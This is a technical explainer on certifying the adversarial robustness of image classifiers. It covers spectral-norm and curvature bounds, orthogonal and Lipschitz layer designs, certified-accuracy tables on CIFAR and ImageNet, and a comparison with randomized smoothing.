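Suppose the gap is 0.9 and its Lipschitz constant is 3. The radius is then 0.9/3 = 0.3. If the gradient at this image has length 1 and the curvature is at most 2, the formula gives a radius of 0.57. Singla and Feizi instead solve a convex optimisation problem, which gives a radius at least as large as the formula's.

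The spectral norm enters through κ. For a network with one convolutional layer, a smooth activation and a fully connected layer with weights W,

$$\kappa\;\le\;b\,\max_j|W_{y,j}-W_{t,j}|\;\|J\|_2^2 ,$$

where b is the largest second derivative of the activation, about 0.77 for tanh. ReLU does not qualify, because its slope jumps at zero. The convolution's norm appears squared, but an overestimate does limited damage because s is computed exactly. Raising the norm bound by half in the example raises κ from 2 to 4.5 and lowers the radius from 0.57 to 0.45.

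The table shows results on handwritten digits for a network with five filters. Singla and Feizi applied CNN-Cert, an earlier certification method, to the same networks.

| Curvature penalty | Standard accuracy | Certified at radius 0.5 | Average radius, CNN-Cert | Average radius, curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.35% | 0% | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 94.85% | 75.26% | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| 0.02 | 93.18% | 74.42% | 0.24 | 0.90 |
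| 0.03 | 91.97% | 72.89% | 0.25 | 0.92 |

Without the curvature penalty, the curvature certificate is only 18% better than CNN-Cert. Most of its advantage comes from training the network to have low curvature, which helps CNN-Cert much less. The gap at a penalty of 0.01, 0.84 against 0.21, is therefore partly due to training the network for the curvature certificate and not for CNN-Cert.

Singla and Feizi also combined the penalty with adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, they certified 29.26% of the test images at radius 0.5, with a standard accuracy of 46.56%. An attack limited to the same radius left 31.98% of the images correctly classified. The true robust accuracy must lie between the certified and attacked figures, so a better certificate could have added at most 2.7 points, and the main limit was the network itself.

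### Why orthogonal layers avoid the slack

Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) argue in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* that a penalty does not guarantee any particular Lipschitz constant until training has converged. A 1-Lipschitz network avoids this problem because every layer has norm at most 1 by construction. Its product bound can also be much tighter.

The product bound was ten times too high for the earlier pair of layers A and B because each layer shrank the direction that the other preserved. This mismatch cannot occur with orthogonal layers, which preserve the length of every input change. The product of any number of orthogonal layers is also orthogonal, so the bound of 1 is exact if there are no activations or pooling. For a circular convolution with equal numbers of input and output channels, J is orthogonal exactly when all singular values of every frequency matrix G(ω) are 1.

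The reshaped-kernel bound is loose for orthogonal layers. For an orthogonal layer with c input and c output channels and a k × k kernel that fits inside the image, the average of G(ω)G(ω)\* over all frequencies is TTᵀ. Every term in the average is the identity, so T has norm exactly 1, and the same argument applies to U. The squared entries of R add up to c, and R has at most kc non-zero singular values, so its norm is at least 1/√k, as is the norm of S. The reshaped-kernel bound therefore lies between √k and k, while the true norm is 1. For ten orthogonal layers with 3 × 3 kernels, the product of the bounds would be at least 3⁵ = 243 times the product of the true norms. Designers of these layers use the structure of the convolution instead.

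### Three ways to build an orthogonal convolution

Trockman and Kolter's method of 2021 uses the Cayley transform. If V is skew-symmetric, meaning that Vᵀ = −V, then

$$W=(I-V)(I+V)^{-1}$$

is orthogonal. The eigenvalues of V are imaginary numbers iθ, and each becomes (1 − iθ)/(1 + iθ), which has absolute value 1. To build a convolution, the program transforms the kernel and applies the complex version of this formula at every frequency. The method therefore relies on the exact Fourier decomposition and needs no upper bound. It cannot produce every orthogonal matrix: as Luo and colleagues note, it misses those with an eigenvalue of −1. In two dimensions, for example, it can produce a rotation by any angle except 180°.

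Skew-orthogonal convolution (SOC), also from 2021, uses the matrix exponential. If A is skew-symmetric, then

$$\exp(A)=I+A+\tfrac12A^2+\tfrac16A^3+\cdots$$

is orthogonal. When A is a convolution, the program can compute each term by applying the same convolution again, without a Fourier transform. But it has to stop after a finite number of terms, and the result is then only approximately orthogonal. If we stop at A⁵, the norm can be at most 1.001 when A has norm 1. When A has norm 4, the result has norm 4.1. An upper bound on the norm of A, such as the reshaped-kernel bound, can therefore limit the truncation error. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, cite earlier work showing that SOC layers can have a Lipschitz constant above 1 for this reason.

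Their own layer, called BRO, avoids the series. It starts from a tall matrix V and computes

$$W=I-2V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}.$$

The matrix V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects a vector onto the space spanned by the columns of V. Subtracting the projection twice reverses that part of the vector and leaves the rest alone, so the vector's length does not change. A single BRO layer is a reflection and cannot represent most orthogonal maps, but a stack of them is more flexible.

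BRO also works frequency by frequency and relies on the exact decomposition. To reduce the effect of wrapping around, the implementation pads the image with zeros, applies the circular layer and crops the border of the output. Padding with zeros preserves the image's Euclidean norm and cropping cannot increase it, so the layer's spectral norm stays at most 1.

### Rescaling an ordinary convolution

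The almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) of Prach and Lampert, from 2022, starts with any matrix A and divides each column by a suitable number. Let d_i be the sum of the absolute values in row i of AᵀA, and let D be the diagonal matrix of these sums. Because 2|x_i x_j| ≤ x_i² + x_j², every vector x satisfies

$$\|Ax\|_2^2=x^{\top}A^{\top}Ax\;\le\;\sum_i d_i\,x_i^2 .$$

Substituting x = D^(−1/2)y shows that AD^(−1/2) has norm at most 1.

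For a convolution, AᵀA comes from convolving the kernel with itself, so AOL uses the same sums of absolute weights as the first step of the repeated-convolution bound. AOL therefore divides the running filter by √8, the smallest divisor that works for every image size.

With many channels, AOL often divides by too much. For a 64 × 64 matrix with standard normal entries, the row sums are about 466, so AOL divides by their square root, about 21.6, while the norm is only about 16. The rescaled matrix has a norm of about 0.74, and with 512 rows and columns this falls to about 0.46. Delattre and colleagues make the same criticism and propose spectral rescaling, which is based on Gram iteration.

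Gram iteration helps because the argument also works for powers of AᵀA. If E is the diagonal matrix of the absolute row sums of (AᵀA)², then AE^(−1/4) has norm at most 1. Higher powers also give valid rescalings. As the power grows, the divisors for a typical matrix all approach the spectral norm, and the rescaling becomes ordinary spectral normalisation, which brings the largest singular value to 1 but may leave the others small. More Gram steps therefore tighten the norm bound without necessarily bringing the layer closer to orthogonal.

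Convex potential layers (CPL), also from 2022, use an upper bound on the norm in a residual block:

$$x\;\mapsto\;x-\frac{2}{\|A\|_2^2}\,A^{\top}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax+b).$$

The residual block's Jacobian is I − (2/‖A‖₂²)AᵀPA, where P is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are 0 or 1. The eigenvalues of AᵀPA lie between 0 and ‖A‖₂², so those of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1, and the block is 1-Lipschitz. The usual rule for residual blocks would give a constant of up to 3. The 1-Lipschitz guarantee can fail if the estimate of ‖A‖₂ is too low. If power iteration underestimates the norm by 3.3%, as it did on average after ten rounds on the random matrices discussed earlier, the constant can reach 1.14.

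In 2023, Araujo and colleagues combined the ideas behind CPL and AOL in SDP-based Lipschitz layers (SLL). Juston and colleagues extended that approach to residual blocks with several inner layers, but tested it on tabular data rather than images.

### Replacing convolutions with shifts

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes its network as free of convolutions. The network multiplies the channels at every pixel by an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of the channels by one pixel in each of four directions, and multiplies by further orthogonal matrices. Each step preserves length. Together the steps amount to a convolution whose 3 × 3 kernel uses only the centre and its four neighbours, but the program never has to transform that convolution or bound its norm.

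The paper motivates the shifts with a theorem that, under circular padding, a filter with one input and one output channel preserves length only if it has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. The theorem is false for very small images. For example, applying the filter [2/3, −1/3, 2/3] vertically and then horizontally to a 3 × 3 image preserves length, but the combined filter has nine non-zero weights. The proof misuses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality in its last step.

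The result does hold for larger images, such as 5 × 5 or more for a 3 × 3 filter. In one dimension, convolving the filter with itself gives a kernel whose end entry is the product of the filter's first and last non-zero weights. If these are two different weights, JᵀJ is the identity only if their product is zero, which is impossible. So JᵀJ can be the identity only if the filter has a single non-zero weight. The reshaped-kernel bound is also loosest for these filters.

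Each training step replaces an orthogonal matrix X with X·exp(Δ), where Δ is skew-symmetric and small enough that a few terms of the exponential's power series usually suffice. The errors accumulate, so once per epoch the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Training uses a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. Because the certificate assumes a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, bounding the final matrices' norms at higher precision, for example with Gram iteration, would be prudent.

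### Certified accuracy from 2021 to January 2026

Certified accuracy counts only images that the network classifies correctly. The generated images in the table come from diffusion models, which produce pictures similar to the training data. Hu and colleagues report the figures for LipNeXt, and Lai and colleagues list the others.

| Data and network | Parameters | Extra images | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
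|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Cayley (2021) | 21 million | None | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| CIFAR-10, AOL (2022) | 136 million | None | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10, BRO (2025) | 68 million | None | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt (2026) | 64 million | None | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | None | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
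| CIFAR-10, BRO (2025) | 68 million | 4 million generated | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt (2026) | 512 million | Generated | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100, BRO (2025) | 68 million | None | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100, LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | None | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100, BRO (2025) | 68 million | 1 million generated | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
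| CIFAR-100, LipNeXt (2026) | 512 million | Generated | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| ImageNet, BRO (2025) | 86 million | None | 49.3% | 37.6% | 27.9% | 19.6% |
| ImageNet, BRO (2025) | 86 million | 2 million generated | 52.3% | 40.7% | 30.3% | 21.6% |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt (2026) | 2 billion | None | 57.0% | 41.2% | Not reported | Not reported |

The ImageNet result at 36/255 is a smaller advance than it looks. LipNeXt beats the BRO network trained without extra images by 3.6 points, but the one trained with them by only 0.5, and it has about 23 times as many parameters. For radius 1, Hu and colleagues trained a separate two-billion-parameter network, which reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for LiResNet, an earlier network with 51 million parameters.

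Some of the differences reflect a trade-off between clean accuracy and certified accuracy at larger radii. AOL has the lowest clean accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks in the table, but the highest certified accuracy at radius 108/255 among those trained without extra images.

The type of layer matters little. Lai and colleagues put seven kinds into the same architecture, with the same loss and the same generated images, and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 ranged from 76.4% to 78.3%. An ordinary convolution with penalised norms reached 78.1%, almost the same as BRO. That convolution's certificate depends on power iteration, so we need a proper upper bound on the finished network before we can rely on it. The Cayley layer reached 77.7%, compared with 61.4% in the original 2021 network. Most of those 16 points must come from the larger architecture, the loss and the extra images, because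 both networks made the layer orthogonal in the same way.

### What a radius of 36/255 looks like

A change of length 36/255 can lighten a single pixel by about 20 steps out of 255 in all three colour channels. The same length spread evenly over an 8 × 8 patch can shift each value by about 2.6 steps. Turning one black pixel white is a change of length √3 ≈ 1.73, which is larger than 1 and every radius in the table.

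Rounding an image's pixel values to whole brightness levels can change the image by more than the usual test radius of 36/255. Each value moves by up to half a level, with an average squared error of 1/12 of a squared level. For a 32 × 32 colour image, the total change has a length of about √(3072/12)/255 = 16/255. For a 224 × 224 image, it is about 112/255, or about three times the usual radius.

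These certificates therefore cover changes too small for a person to notice, including worst-case ones. They give no guarantee against a sticker, a shadow or a small rotation, which usually changes an image by far more. Requiring a guarantee even at this tiny distance lowers accuracy noticeably. On ImageNet, LipNeXt's accuracy is 57.0% without the guarantee and 41.2% with it.

### Randomized smoothing

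Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed for this purpose in 2019, needs no spectral norms. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If an image moves by r, its cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and only a limited share of the answers can change. Suppose the winning class has probability p > 1/2 under the noise. The worst case is a flat boundary between the classes, for which the probability drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above 1/2 as long as

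$$r<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.32.

We cannot compute p exactly for a large network, so the program estimates a lower bound from samples. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, with a chance of up to 0.1% that the sampled copies were unrepresentative and the certificate is wrong from the start. Repeated attacks do not increase this chance. Among 10,000 certificates, we would expect up to ten to be false. A Lipschitz certificate has no such sampling error, although rounding or a programming mistake can still make it false.

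The number of samples also limits the radius. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. With σ = 0.25, no image can get a certified radius above 0.95. A Lipschitz certificate takes one network evaluation per image. Hu and colleagues report that randomized smoothing usually takes thousands to tens of thousands, and that most studies therefore certify at most 1,000 test images.

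On CIFAR-10, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* lists 60.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.25 and 43.4% at 0.5 for basic smoothing with σ = 0.25. The smaller LipNeXt network without extra images is close to this, with 59.2% at 72/255 ≈ 0.28 and 45.9% at 108/255 ≈ 0.42. With generated images, LipNeXt reaches 68.6% at 72/255, clearly above basic smoothing's result at the slightly smaller radius of 0.25. Newer smoothing methods also do better than the basic one.

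On ImageNet, smoothing probably still leads at radius 1. For both noise levels, the same paper's figures for basic smoothing drop to zero on ImageNet at half the radius where they do on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the ImageNet figures are in the wrong columns. If we double the ImageNet radii to correct this, smoothing with σ = 0.5 certifies 36.8% at radius 1, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt.

### Is the Lipschitz limit to blame, or ReLU?

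*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) shows that when a ReLU network computes |x|, the product of its layers' Lipschitz bounds is at least 2, although |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1. This suggests that limiting each layer separately reduces expressive power. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the same minimum holds for Euclidean distances, at least with one hidden layer.

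Anil, Lucas and Grosse replied in 2019 that the activation was at fault. They proposed GroupSort, which sorts the numbers within small groups instead of setting negative ones to zero. With groups of two it is called MaxMin. It solves the |x| problem in three steps:

1. Map x to the pair (x, −x)/√2. This layer has norm 1.
2. Sort the pair, which gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2.
3. Subtract the second number from the first and divide by √2. This layer also has norm 1, and the result is |x|.

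The product bound is now 1, which is the true Lipschitz constant. MaxMin only sorts numbers, so it preserves the length of a small change, whereas ReLU removes the part of the change that falls on units that are off. A stack of orthogonal layers with MaxMin between them therefore preserves that length from input to output. Lai and colleagues state that MaxMin also works better than ReLU in practice. LipNeXt takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged. If it does this to half the channels, the activation is equivalent to MaxMin up to a rotation. Hu and colleagues found that the choice among such activations changed certified accuracy at 36/255 by less than one point on both CIFAR data sets.

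The reply therefore answers the |x| example but leaves open whether 1-Lipschitz networks have enough capacity for real images. In principle, a 1-Lipschitz function can separate any two sets of images. Half the difference between an image's distances to the two sets is 1-Lipschitz, and its sign gives the nearer set. This function certifies each training image up to half its distance from the other set. Two photographs that typically differ by 20 brightness steps per value are about 4.3 apart at CIFAR size, and half that distance is far larger than a radius of 36/255. But this function only memorises the training images and may classify new ones badly.

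Lai and colleagues argue that Lipschitz networks have limited capacity, using a theorem that relates training loss to test error. The theorem shows that if a network's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well it can fit random labels, is low, then its training loss cannot be far below its test error. Both can still be low. The paper's bound on the complexity is also too weak to show that the complexity is low. For a Lipschitz constant of 1, the bound is the average length of an image divided by the target margin. A CIFAR image with values around 0.5 has length 28, so the bound exceeds 1, the maximum possible complexity, unless the target margin is above 28. Certifying a radius of 36/255 needs a margin of only 0.2.

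In experiments on CIFAR-10, a shortage of training data is currently the main limit on certified accuracy. Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters without extra images lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Adding generated images to the larger network's training raised it to 54.9%.

On ImageNet, which has many more training images, larger networks still do better. In tests on 400 of its classes, quadrupling the network's width raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Quadrupling the depth, from 32 to 128 layers, added only 0.6 points. Even the two-billion-parameter network reaches only 57.0% clean accuracy, well below the 73.4% of the ordinary ResNet-34 in the penalty experiments.
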